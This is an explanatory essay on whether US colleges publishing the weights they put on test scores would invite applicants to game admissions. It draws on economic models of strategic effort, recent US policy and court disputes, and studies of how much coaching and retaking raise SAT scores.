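# Publishing the weights on test scores in college admissions: does it invite gaming?

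## What admissions weights are and how much colleges disclose

Admissions weights set how much each part of a college application counts toward an applicant's overall rating. The weight on a test score or grade average is the amount that one more point adds to that rating. In many countries applicants know the weights and can calculate their own ratings before they apply. Selective colleges in the United States mostly list the factors they consider but don't disclose the weights. Since 2024 federal officials, civil rights groups and some professors have pressed these colleges to disclose more. The standard objection is that applicants who know how much a test score counts will focus on raising it, that the score will then be less informative to the college, and that families who can pay for tutoring will gain most.

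### The index and its terms

Anything about an applicant that enters the rating is a scored feature: a test score, grades, class rank. If the college multiplies each scored feature by its weight and adds up the results, the sum is an admissions index. Take two features, a test score T and grades G, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and let w be the weight on the test. Then

index = w × T + (1 − w) × G

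Suppose w is 0.6 and one place is left. Ana has a test score of 80 and grades of 70, so her index is 48 + 28 = 76. Ben has a test score of 65 and grades of 90, so his is 39 + 36 = 75. Ana gets the place. If the college had set w at 0.4, Ana would have 74 and Ben 80, and Ben would get the place.

If Ben knows that w is 0.6, he can also work out how to close his gap of one index point. Each extra test point adds 0.6 to his index and each extra grade point adds 0.4, so he draws level with about 1.7 more test points or 2.5 more grade points. Which he should try for depends on his cost of effort, c, which is the time and money he gives up to gain one more point. Applicants with more resources have a lower c.

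A published weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale it applies to. If a college announces "60 percent test, 40 percent grades," applicants also need to know how it converts test scores and grades into points on its index. The SAT, the most familiar US admissions test, runs from 400 to 1600. If the college spread 60 points of a 100-point index evenly over that 1,200-point range, one SAT point would add only 0.05 to the index.

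The admissions office values T only as a sign of preparation, meaning readiness for college study. If Ben learns the algebra he missed in tenth grade, his score rises because he is better prepared, and we call this improvement. Gaming is effort that raises his score without making him better prepared, such as learning to eliminate wrong answers from the way the test's writers phrase them. Much real test prep mixes the two, which is one reason people disagree about how bad it is.

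In holistic review, readers judge the whole application, including essays and recommendations, without a public formula. In a purely holistic process, the weights exist only as averages. A statistician with the files could estimate how much ten more test points raised an applicant's chances, but readers may never have applied that figure to anyone. Readers may also be more impressed by a score of 65 from a school where the average is 45 than by the same score from a school where the average is 75. A college that works this way would have to adopt weights before it could publish them.

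### Degrees of disclosure

Disclosure means telling applicants the admissions rule, and opacity means keeping some or all of it from them. Colleges can disclose the rule to many different degrees, and Ben's position shows how useful each step toward full disclosure is to an applicant.

- A list of factors. Ben learns that the college looks at tests, grades and essays. He does not learn which of them matters most.
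- Ratings. Many US colleges fill in the Common Data Set, a standard annual questionnaire on which they mark each factor as "very important", "important", "considered" or "not considered". A college with w at 0.6 and a college with w at 0.4 could both mark tests and grades "very important", and Ben could not tell them apart.
- A minimum score. Ben learns whether the college will consider him at all, and nothing about what counts above the line.
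- Published weights. Ben knows that w is 0.6. He may still not know how the college converts his grades to the common scale, or whether readers can overrule the index.
- A full formula. With the scales, bonuses and tie-breaks in hand, Ben can compute his own index. He still cannot know the score he needs, because that depends on who else applies, though past years' cutoffs give him a fair idea.

A college can disclose some parts of its admissions process more fully than others. *Transparency and Percent Plans* (Kapor, 2024) describes how the University of Texas at Austin has scored applicants since 1997. An "academic index" is a linear function of grades and class rank, with parameters that vary by intended major. A "personal achievement index" covers essays, personal circumstances and some numerical measures, such as the ratio of an applicant's SAT score to their high school's average. The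 university then admits applicants whose weighted sum of the two indices is above a cutoff. It told applicants what went into the personal index, but never published the formula or the weights. Over the same years, a Texas law known as a percent plan guaranteed admission to students above a stated class rank, and that part of the process was entirely public.

McLean (2026), in *Should elite colleges share academic cutoffs for admissions?*, reported on 5 October 2026 that none of the eight Ivy League universities publishes minimum academic requirements, and neither do Stanford, Duke or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). US public universities that admit most of their applicants often publish such requirements.

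### Known formulas abroad, private judgement in the United States

Kapor writes that elite universities in many countries rank all or most applicants by linear functions of a few scores and grades, and that applicants know the functions. Selective US universities use criteria that they do not explicitly disclose. Ten Yale professors whom the university's president had asked to study public distrust of higher education draw a similar contrast in the *Report of the Yale Committee on Trust in Higher Education* (2026). They argue that in most countries, a system with this much public subsidy and this much at stake would rest on transparent rules such as entrance examinations.

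The committee traces the difference between admissions in the United States and elsewhere to the 1920s, when Yale and other Ivy League colleges began to assess applicants' "personality and character" and used these subjective criteria to limit the number of Jewish students. The quotas collapsed after the Second World War, but colleges continued to use judgement to compose a class. Yale's present form of this practice goes back to a 1967 letter in which President Kingman Brewster asked for future leaders, for motivation and moral seriousness alongside ability, and for variety in the class. The committee calls these principles worthy, but objects that the resulting process is hard to explain and, on the available evidence, favours wealthy applicants.

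Holistic review, as colleges have practised it, has not kept family income out of admissions decisions. The committee cites research by the economists Chetty, Deming and Friedman, who compared applicants with the same SAT or ACT scores. Those from the richest 1 percent of families had substantially better chances at highly selective private colleges than those from middle-class and upper-middle-class families. About half of the gap came from preferences for the children of alumni, and about a quarter from athletic recruitment. This matters for the argument about gaming because the usual defence of opacity is that it protects applicants who cannot afford to respond to a formula. The finding does not show that a published formula would be fairer, however, because alumni preferences and athletic recruitment have nothing to do with test preparation.

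Admissions weights concern only a minority of American colleges. *Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education* (Hallward-Driemeier, Sencer and Brown, 2025), a briefing for university research administrators, counts 3,552 institutions with open admission, two thirds of all those that take undergraduates. Nearly half of US undergraduates attend one. These colleges do not rank applicants, so they have no weights to disclose. Among the remaining institutions, 64 percent required or considered test scores in the autumn of 2023.

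### Two Supreme Court rulings

Between 2003 and 2023, the law gave selective colleges a reason to avoid formulas. Kapor notes that a college that considered race in those years could not legally do so through a publicly known formula or points system. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's undergraduate points system, which automatically gave every applicant from an underrepresented racial minority 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld the Michigan law school's practice of considering race as part of an individual reading of each file.

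*Gratz* did not forbid a college to publish the weight it put on test scores. But a college whose readers considered race could not publish a formula that accounted for all of its decisions, because race had to stay outside the formula. It is unclear how much of American colleges' secrecy this explains. The University of Texas at Austin kept the weights of its personal index private even for the class that entered in 2002, which it admitted without considering race.

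In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that colleges may not use race as a factor in admissions. The ruling removed the obstacle that *Gratz* had posed to a complete public formula, but it does not require any college to adopt one. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, which requires someone to read the essays.

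### The dispute since 2025

On 1 October 2025 the White House invited nine universities to sign a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". The nine were Arizona, Brown, Dartmouth, MIT, Pennsylvania, Southern California, Texas at Austin, Vanderbilt and Virginia. Signatories would get preferential access to federal grants and other benefits. In return they would base admissions decisions on "objective criteria published on the University's website", evaluate the decisions against those criteria, and require nearly all undergraduate applicants to take a standardized test. The Justice Department would review compliance. A university that violated the compact would lose the benefits for at least a year and return the federal money it received in the year of the violation.

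The clause on criteria does not mention weights. A list of factors, a minimum score or a full formula could each count as published criteria, although a promise to evaluate decisions against them suggests criteria that an auditor could check. The White House asked for comments by 20 October and signatures by 21 November. MIT declined on 10 October. By 20 October, most of the other invited universities had also declined, and none of the nine had signed.

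Calls for disclosure have also come from the other side of the argument over race in admissions. In September 2024 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, published *Provide transparency on how test scores are used*, which urged colleges to tell prospective applicants how they consider scores in holistic review, and urged state legislatures to require it. The coalition needs to know how much scores count to judge whether using them adds to racial disparities, and the federal government needs the same information to judge whether colleges still favour some races over others.

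The Yale committee's ten members issued a unanimous report on 10 April 2026. Yale had just admitted 4.2 percent of its applicants. On its admissions website, it told applicants that it had no score cutoffs and that relatively low scores "can still be helpful". The committee found the lack of any clear academic standard hard to reconcile with a mission of academic excellence. It recommended what it called a standard of candor, under which Yale would use only criteria that it is willing to describe publicly and defend openly. It also recommended a public minimum, such as a lowest acceptable SAT score or an entrance examination of Yale's own. This would spare some students from applying with no chance of admission and assure everyone else that the students Yale admits can do the work.

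The committee did not ask Yale to publish weights. Publishing a minimum discloses more than publishing nothing but less than publishing weights, and it changes incentives mainly for applicants near that minimum. The committee also observed that telling applicants that everything matters leaves them "scrambling to second-guess what the university wants", which weakens the case for secrecy. As of McLean's report in October 2026, neither Yale nor any other Ivy League university had published a minimum.

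The largest federal effort is the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), a survey. President Trump ordered an expansion of federal admissions reporting on 7 August 2025, and eight days later the U.S. Department of Education's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) set out the plan for ACTS. Selective four-year colleges must report how many students applied, were admitted and enrolled for each combination of race and sex, with further breakdowns by test-score quintile, grade quintile, family income and parents' education. The department's stated purpose is to find colleges that still give preferences by race.

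These are outcomes, and the weights cannot be deduced from them. Suppose test scores and grades rank a pool of applicants in the same order. A college with w at 0.6 and a college with w at 0.4 would then admit the same people and send identical tables to the federal government. In a real pool, test scores and grades are less closely correlated, so the tables would carry some information about the test's weight. But essays, athletic recruitment and alumni preferences also affect admission rates, and an applicant looking at the tables could not separate the test's effect from theirs.

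Seventeen states sued over the survey on 11 March 2026, a week before the original deadline for submissions. On 3 April a federal judge in Massachusetts barred the department from enforcing the survey against them. On 24 April the judge, Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Motion of Intervenors for Preliminary Injunctive Relief*, extended that protection to six associations of colleges and six individual colleges. Saylor held that the department probably has the authority to collect the data, but that it probably acted illegally by drawing up the survey in a "rushed and chaotic" way to meet the president's 120-day deadline. The law firm Ogletree Deakins estimated that the order newly protected about 178 institutions and left more than 2,000 subject to the survey. One of the associations includes all eight Ivy League universities, Stanford, Duke and MIT, so the order exempted many of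 the colleges whose methods people most want to know about.

According to The National Law Review's *Massachusetts and Other States Sued the U.S. Department of Education* (2026), the injunctions were still in force in July. By then, the department had asked the court to send the survey back for a fuller justification without cancelling it, and the court had set a hearing for 21 July.

The data may be poor even from colleges that did respond. *Institutions Outline Challenges Collecting ACTS Data* (Inside Higher Ed, 30 September 2026) describes a study of 596 institutions by the Urban Institute and the Association for Institutional Research. Only 17 percent of the institutions had all seven years of undergraduate data that the survey required, and 87 percent said ambiguous definitions had made the work harder.

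The Justice Department has separately tried to get individual applicants' records from Harvard. It sued in February 2026, and a judge dismissed the case on 2 November. Chiasson and Spenner (2026) explain in *Federal Judge Dismisses Admissions Lawsuit Against Harvard* that the judge dismissed it because the government had not properly sought voluntary compliance before suing. The ruling did not settle whether Harvard must hand over the records, and the government may sue again. An analyst could estimate the weights implicit in Harvard's decisions far better from such records than from the ACTS tables, but the records would go to the government, not to applicants.

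### The argument that publication invites gaming

None of these proposals has yet led a selective US college to tell applicants how much each test point counts toward admission.

1. When a college publishes its weights, applicants learn them.
2. Applicants shift effort towards the scored features that now promise the largest gain in the index for the time and money spent.
3. The shift raises their scores more than it raises their preparation.
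4. Some applicants, chiefly those with more resources, can make the shift more cheaply than others.
5. Therefore selection becomes less accurate, because the index more often ranks a less prepared applicant above a better prepared one, and less fair, because places move towards applicants with a low cost of effort.

Differences in cost matter because they can make the gains from gaming unequal. If Ana and Ben each gained ten test points by gaming, each index would rise by 6, Ana would still lead by one point, and the college would still choose her. But if only Ben can pay for the course, his index rises to 81 against Ana's 76, and he takes her place though he is no better prepared than before. Any unequal gain can make admissions less accurate, including one that comes from a knack for multiple-choice tests, but the charge of unfairness depends on applicants with more money gaining more.

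The argument also depends on what applicants would have done without the announcement. If they already guess that the test counts heavily and pay for tutoring for that reason, publishing the test's weight, w, may change their behaviour very little.

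## How a published weight redirects applicants' effort

Take Cara, an applicant who knows w and can raise both her test score and her grades, but finds each further point harder to gain than the one before. Let t be the number of test points she gains and g the number of grade points. If her costs are quadratic, she picks t and g to make this sum as large as possible:

w × t + (1 − w) × g − ½ × c_T × t² − ½ × c_G × g²

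The first two terms are what she adds to her admissions index. The last two are what the effort costs her, in index points. Once she has gained t test points, the next one costs her about c_T × t, so a higher c means that points get expensive sooner. She stops when the next test point costs as much as it adds to her index, which is w, and she treats grades the same way. So

t = w / c_T and g = (1 − w) / c_G

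Her gain on each feature equals its weight divided by its cost.

### A worked example

Suppose c_T is 0.05 and c_G is 0.1, so that test points are easier to gain than grade points. Suppose also that each grade point Cara gains adds 1 to her preparation, but each test point adds only 0.2, since part of what she practises is useful only in the exam.

| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Test points gained | 10 | 16 |
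| Grade points gained | 5 | 2 |
| Rise in index | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Cost of effort, in index points | 3.75 | 6.6 |
| Rise in preparation | 7 | 5.2 |

At the higher weight, Cara puts in more effort and her index rises further, but she ends up less prepared. An admissions officer who treated the rise in her index as a rise in preparation would be nearly right at w = 0.5 but badly wrong at w = 0.8.

The direction of this result depends on the assumption that each test point adds 0.2 points to Cara's preparation. If the college put all the weight on grades, she would gain 10 grade points and 10 points of preparation. If it put all the weight on the test, she would gain 20 test points but only 4 points of preparation. If each test point instead added 0.6 points, the test-only rule would yield 12 points of preparation, and a heavier test weight would leave her better prepared. The two rules break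 even at 0.5, and only evidence on what students learn from test preparation can show whether the actual figure is above or below that.

The example also doesn't imply that the college should set w at zero. Cara would then put the most effort into preparation, but the college would lose whatever information the scores hold about the preparation applicants already have.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) use the same quadratic cost for any number of features and reach the same rule, that behaviour shifts by the weight divided by the cost. They also observed how people responded to known weights in Kenya, where 1,557 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the researchers offered randomly chosen participants money for increasing one kind of phone use. One offer was 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent,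 up to 250 shillings.

Participants did more of the behaviours they were paid for, especially the easy ones. Each additional cent offered per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each additional cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. Participants also increased the three other behaviours the researchers compared, though the estimate for missed incoming calls was too noisy to rule out chance. This is good evidence that people follow a published weight, and that how far they follow it depends on the effort required. It provides little information about how strongly students would respond, since they would have to change months of work instead of a week's phone habits.

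### Effort when places are scarce

In Cara's calculation, every index point is equally valuable to her. In a real admissions round, points help her only if they move her past other applicants, who are also working to raise their own index. If index points take every applicant as much effort as they take Cara, and all of them know that w is 0.8, each puts in effort equivalent to 6.6 index points and nobody overtakes anybody, as when Ana and Ben made equal gains.

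Liu, Garg and Borgs prove a more general version in *Strategic ranking* (2022). In their model, an applicant's score is her skill multiplied by a function of her effort, the college admits by rank, and the same effort is equally burdensome for everyone. If reaching a certain score is worth the effort for one applicant, reaching at least that score is worth it for anyone more skilled, because she can get there with less effort. Each applicant therefore ends up with the chance of admission that her skill alone would have given her.

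The effort may be wasted, and applicants may be worse prepared than they would have been under another weight, but the college still admits the same people. It may admit different people if raising a score is harder for some applicants than for others, or if applicants have different beliefs about the admissions rule.

### What applicants believed beforehand

Publication can change Cara's effort only by changing what she believes. Before the college announces anything, she works from a guess, and her gain in test points is the guess divided by c_T. When the college announces w, her gain changes by

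(w − guess) / c_T

With c_T at 0.05, the applicant changes her test target by 2 points for every 0.1 by which her guess was wrong. Suppose the college announces a weight of 0.8. If she had guessed 0.5, she raises her target from 10 test points to 16, as critics of disclosure fear. If she had guessed 0.8, she doesn't change her targets. If she had guessed 0.9, she lowers her test target from 18 points to 16 and raises her grade target from 1 point to 2, which increases her gain in preparation from 4.6 to 5.2.

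Wrong guesses can also determine who gets in. Dina and Eli start with the same test score, grades and costs as Cara. The college has set w at 0.8 and told no one. Dina guesses 0.9 and Eli guesses 0.7.

| | Dina (guesses 0.9) | Eli (guesses 0.7) | Either, once told 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test points gained | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Grade points gained | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rise in index | 14.6 | 11.8 | 13.2 |
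| Rise in preparation | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

While the weight is secret, Dina finishes 2.8 index points ahead of Eli, even though she is less prepared. Publishing the weight removes that gap without changing their combined effort on the test.

Uncertainty alone does not reduce test effort in this model. An applicant who thinks that 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely does best, on average, by acting as if w were 0.8, because the index rises in proportion to the weight. If she dislikes risk, she will spread her effort more evenly, since points on both features protect her against a bad guess. Secrecy therefore discourages test preparation only if applicants guess too low or dislike risk.

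Two considerations suggest that many applicants' guesses about the weight are not far off. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, point out that some features are so obviously relevant that nobody needs to be told they count. For those features, only detailed disclosure of how they enter the decision can increase gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, observe that information about a secret rule tends to leak through the decisions themselves, which gives insiders an advantage over outsiders. Neither point shows whether the typical applicant guesses too high or too low, and the effect of publication depends on that.

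### Paying for one task out of several

The worry that rewarding one thing draws effort away from another is much older than the dispute over admissions. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when an employer should pay for easily measured results if the job also includes work that is hard to measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

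In the version of their model that best fits the opponents' case, a teacher has one pool of attention for all her work, and how hard she finds the work depends only on the total amount. An hour spent on test material is then as hard for her as an hour spent on creative thinking, so she will divide her time between the two only if they pay equally well. The school cannot pay for creative thinking because it cannot measure it. Any reward for test scores, however small, therefore gives her a reason to move all her time to test material.

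Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract when only part of the work can be measured. Their proof concerns a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and helpful. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner should pay nothing extra for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the homeowner asks. A contractor who wouldn't work without a bonus would do nothing for a fixed wage.

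The answer changes when one task makes the other easier. In the teaching example, with only basic skills measurable, the best reward for them is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more work on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ measures how much work on one task raises the cost of a little more work on the other, and C₂₂ measures how much work on higher-order thinking raises the cost of doing a little more of it. If the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the school should pay less for test scores. If drilling the basics makes it easier to teach students to think, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay more.

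So far, the effort Cara needs to raise her grades has not depended on how much she studies for the test, and she gained fewer grade points at w = 0.8 only because grades counted for less. Suppose instead that schoolwork and studying for the test compete for the same evenings, so that each test point she gains adds 0.01 to the effort required for her next grade point, and each grade point adds the same amount to the effort required for her next test point. At w = 0.5 she now gains 9.2 test points and 4.1 grade points. At w = 0.8 she gains 15.9 test points and only 0.4 of a grade point, and her gain in preparation falls from 5.9 to 3.6. The same competition can crowd out learning that the index does not measure, such as reading for pleasure, and no choice of w will reward that learning.

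A selective college can't copy the fixed wage, however, because it has to choose among applicants. If it stops rewarding test scores, it will reward grades or essays more. The closest equivalent would be a lottery among everyone above a minimum score, since scoring higher wouldn't improve an applicant's chances. The school in the example also wants the teaching done, whereas the college mainly wants to find the best-prepared applicants, and the effort it provokes is a side effect.

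### Studying, cheating and the choice of weights

In the worked example, every test point brought the same 0.2 of preparation. In practice, students choose how to raise a score, and the weights can also influence that choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan show this with the example of a teacher who grades a course on a test and homework.

A student has a fixed amount of effort to spend. She can study, which raises both marks. She can cheat on the test, which raises only the test mark, or copy homework answers from the internet, which raises only the homework mark. The teacher sees the marks but not what produced them. Let one unit of effort have these effects:

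| | Test mark | Homework mark |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 |
| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | +3 |

A teacher can get a student to spend all their effort on studying, even though cheating raises the test mark faster and copying raises the homework mark faster. If test and homework each count for half, a unit of studying adds 2 to the final grade, while a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 0.8, cheating adds 2.4 and studying still adds 2, so the student cheats. When effort has constant returns, as in this table, studying adds the most as long as the weight on the test is between one third and two thirds.

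Now let each shortcut add 5 instead of 3. The student can replace a unit of studying with 0.4 units of cheating and 0.4 units of copying. Her marks stay the same and she has 0.2 units of effort left over to raise them further. No set of weights will make her study. In general, the teacher can induce studying alone only if

(study's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect) ≥ 1

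The left side is 1.33 when the shortcuts add 3 and 0.8 when they add 5.

Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this test to any number of activities and features. Some rule can induce a given mix of activities exactly when the student cannot replace effort within that mix with a smaller total amount of effort while keeping every feature at least as high. The result covers every rule under which higher marks never hurt, and they prove that whenever any such rule works, a weighted sum works too. The proportions of the mix don't matter, so if some weights lead the student to divide her time between studying and copying, other weights will lead her to study only. Her total effort and the rate at which returns diminish affect which weights the teacher needs, but not whether suitable weights exist.

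Learning algebra properly raises both a test score and a mathematics grade, while a trick for guessing answers raises only the score. Applicants therefore gain more from learning the algebra if the index balances scores and grades, and more from the trick if it puts too much weight on the test. This gives a college reason to consider the size of a weight before worrying about its publication. If some set of weights makes the algebra the better choice, publishing it helps, because an applicant who wrongly believes that only the test counts will learn the trick instead.

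This result is hard for a college to apply. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how much each activity raises each feature, and a college has at best rough estimates. Their model also has only one student, while a college has thousands of applicants with different shortcuts open to them. The same weights may lead one applicant to study and another to game the test.

### Telling gaming from improvement

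In computer science, strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged change their features in response. *Strategic classification is causal modeling in disguise* notes that much of this work has treated every such change as manipulation. More recent work recognises that people may also be trying to improve themselves. The Kenya study takes the first approach. Björkegren and colleagues state that their model leaves out students who respond to a test by studying and learn more.

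The distinction is hard to apply to test preparation. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who divides what teachers do before a high-stakes test into seven types. Supporters of such tests want teachers to do the first three, which are working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Cheating is plainly gaming. But a teacher who reallocates time from poetry to fractions because fractions are on the test still teaches fractions, and how much better prepared her students are depends on how much the poetry was worth.

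The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg add a case that a simple division into gaming and improvement misses, in which people change their features to correct a mistake that the rule would otherwise make about them. For example, an applicant who had a fever on the day of the test might learn that the test counts for 0.6 and take it again. Her retake matches the usual description of gaming, because her score rises without any improvement in her preparation. But it makes selection more accurate rather than less, because her new index is a better guide to her preparation than the old one.

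### Four conditions for gaming

Cofone and Strandburg wrote about automated decisions such as credit scoring, and argue that officials and companies invoke gaming too readily as a reason for secrecy. They conclude that disclosure cannot seriously increase harmful gaming unless four conditions all hold:

1. The feature is a weak proxy, meaning that it is only loosely tied to what the decision-maker wants to know.
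2. People can change the feature enough to matter.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves the feature without making them more deserving of the outcome.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) repeats the four conditions and proposes a way to detect decision-makers who use the gaming argument as a pretext. The conditions are only a minimum, because the benefits of disclosure may outweigh the harm from gaming even if all four hold.

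Test scores can meet all four conditions. A score is an imperfect sign of preparation, applicants can retake the test, and some practice raises scores without teaching anything else. Publication bears most directly on the third condition, because it lets applicants work out what a gain is worth. If one SAT point adds 0.05 to the index, as in the earlier example, an applicant needs 20 more SAT points to gain one index point. A prep course may be well worth taking for someone who is one index point short, but pointless for someone who is fifteen short and needs 300 more SAT points. How many points a course adds has to be measured.

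Students can get better grades without learning more. They can copy homework, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom, or choose easier courses, and their school can mark more leniently. I think Cofone and Strandburg therefore rate grades too highly when they compare a software company that screens job candidates by their magazine subscriptions with one that screens by grades in software engineering. They argue that anyone can subscribe to a magazine, but the only way to get good grades without learning is to fake them, and an employer can check a transcript. Faking a transcript is hard, but the other methods may not be.

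Essays meet the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that they meet the third. An essay is a weak sign of preparation, and an applicant can rewrite it as often as she likes or pay someone to help. But if a college announces that essays count for 20 percent, she learns how much a better essay is worth, not what readers consider better. Cofone and Strandburg stress that people can game a rule only if they know which changes will help them. Publishing a scoring guide for essays would give applicants that knowledge, so it would be riskier than publishing the weight alone.

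The number of extracurricular activities is the easiest measure to game. Liu and colleagues give the example of a college that learns from its model that students with more activities do better, and starts to reward the number. Applicants can then list many more activities without spending any time on them. This case meets all four conditions, and a published weight would show applicants exactly how much each extra activity listed was worth. The college could weaken the incentive by counting only activities that someone else confirms, or by capping the number that count.

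Class rank is different because students in the same school cannot all raise it. If everyone in a class studies twice as hard, they all learn more, but their ranks may not change. A student can climb by learning more than her classmates, but she can also climb without learning anything by moving to a school with weaker classmates. The fourth condition can therefore hold for rank too, although moving school is an expensive way to meet it.

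The date of publication affects the second condition for every feature. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a feature can be safe from gaming without being permanent, as long as people can no longer change it once they know the rule. Suppose a college announces w = 0.8 in the autumn of Cara's final school year, when her grades are almost complete. She can still gain 16 test points but hardly any grade points, so her preparation rises by only about 3.2, compared with 5.2 if she had known the weight from the start of high school. Late publication therefore shifts effort towards what an applicant can still change in a few weeks, mostly her test score, essays and list of activities.

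Early publication has a further advantage if learning lasts longer than tricks do. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes how Harris and colleagues extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to an evaluator who assesses the same person several times. In their version, real improvement carries over from one round to the next, but gaming must be repeated each time. The evaluator can then induce useful kinds of effort that no rule could induce in a single round. For example, a student who copies one week's homework must copy again the next week, while a ninth-grader who masters algebra benefits in every later mathematics course and on the SAT.

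## How far money and effort can move a test score

In the earlier example, an applicant needed 20 more SAT points to gain one index point. Most careful studies suggest a commercial preparation course adds about that many. Taking the test again usually adds more, partly because most colleges count only an applicant's best result.

### What coaching adds

Comparing a student's scores before and after a course overstates the course's effect. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025), a review of research on test preparation, points out that scores tend to rise between a first and a second test anyway, because students know the format better. Comparing coached students with uncoached ones can also mislead, because students who sign up for a course are often richer and more motivated, and many would have outscored the uncoached students without it. DerSimonian and Laird combined the published results and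 found that studies comparing coached students with national norms gave effects four to five times as large as studies with matched or randomly assigned comparison groups.

Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching*, used a national survey of students who were in tenth grade in 2002 to compare those who had taken a commercial coaching course with those who had not. Among about 1,550 students who had taken both the SAT and the PSAT, a preliminary version of the test, the coached students scored 54 points higher on the SAT. Adjusting for PSAT scores, grades, coursework, family background, homework and signs of motivation reduced the gap to 17 points, 11 in mathematics and 6 in the verbal section. Domingue and Briggs also compared coached and uncoached students whose estimated chances of taking a course were similar. Two versions of this comparison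 gave total gaps of about 19 and 24 points.

The verbal gains were small enough to be due to chance. Neither method can adjust for differences between the groups that the survey did not record. Domingue and Briggs calculated that a moderate difference of this kind could put the true effect anywhere from 5 to 45 points in mathematics and from 0 to 25 in the verbal section.

Their estimates are close to those of earlier studies. Briggs, in *Causal Inference and the Heckman Model*, puts the combined effect in most published research at 20 to 30 points. One of the reviews behind that range, *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT* (1980), covers a Federal Trade Commission study of two commercial schools. Students at one gained almost nothing, and students at the other gained 20 to 30 points on each section, though that figure doesn't separate the effect of coaching from differences in who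 enrolled. The blogger jefftk reports in *SAT Coaching* that Buchmann and colleagues in 2010 estimated gains of about 30 points from commercial classes and about 37 from private tutors. Briggs also examined a study by Jack Kaplan that found larger gains. After a rough correction for self-selection, the gains in its two groups of students would be 35 and 55 points, but the groups were so small that chance could have changed either figure substantially.

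In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the course, so motivation cannot explain the result. Brookings describes five such trials, most of them old or small.

| Programme | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Six-week computerised vocabulary course | About 40 points on the SAT verbal section |
| Ten weeks of test strategy and practice items in mathematics lessons, early 1990s | Substantial gain in ACT mathematics |
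| Nine-week computerised coaching, late 1990s | No statistically significant effect on the SAT, in a small sample |
| Two-year college access programme with ACT preparation, 2010 | No effect on ACT scores |
| Free access to an online course from ACT, Inc. | No effect on ACT scores |

The last trial mostly shows that students ignore free material. More than half of those with access never opened the course, and the rest spent an average of 2.1 hours on it. Students also made little use of the free course that the College Board, which owns the SAT, built with the online teaching provider Khan Academy. In 2017 the College Board associated six to eight hours of practice with a 90-point gain, but it didn't subtract the rise that students would have had anyway. A 2020 follow-up compared users with non-users and associated six hours or more of practice with a 21-point advantage. Only a tenth of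 students practised that long.

All of these figures have two gaps. First, the test has changed. The verbal section now puts much less emphasis on vocabulary, and 97 percent of SAT takers in the class of 2025 took a digital version, according to the College Board's *SAT Participation in the Class of 2025 Surpasses 2 Million Test Takers* (2025). Second, the figures don't cover high-end private tutoring, which can cost $175 to $364 an hour at one large company. Brookings found no rigorous evaluation of it, so nobody knows how much it raises scores for students from the richest families.

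There is some evidence that richer students gain more from commercial courses than other students do. Domingue and Briggs estimated that a course added 24 points for students in the top quarter of socioeconomic status and 7 for everyone else. They suspect that richer students buy better courses. If so, c is lower for these students, and counting who takes courses would not show this difference.

The studies also cannot separate gaming from improvement, because they measure how much coaching changes T but not how much it improves students' performance in college.

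### Who retakes the test, and what they gain

In *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020) studied nearly 14 million students from the high school classes of 2006 to 2014. Just over half took the SAT more than once. Students with family incomes below $50,000 were 21 percentage points less likely to retake it than high-income students. Fees explain only part of this gap, since 53 percent of students who used a fee waiver for their first test did not take a second, which would also have been free. Many low-income students first take the test in twelfth grade, which leaves little time to retake it.

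Students who retake the test may be more ambitious than those who don't, so Goodman and colleagues compared students who scored just below a round number with those who reached it. A student who scores 1290 is almost identical to one who scores 1300, but slightly more likely to retake the test. The difference is only about one percentage point on average, but with 12 million students in this part of the study, it was enough to estimate the effect of retaking.

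Students who retook the test for this reason scored 46 points higher on the second attempt. Their superscores, which combine the best result on each section from different days, rose by 88 points. The extra 42 points came from keeping the better result on each section, so almost half of the gain that most colleges would see did not depend on a higher total score on the second day. Students with low first scores gained 91 points on the second attempt, and those with high first scores gained 22. Some of that difference is probably luck, because students with low first scores are more likely to have had a bad day the first time.

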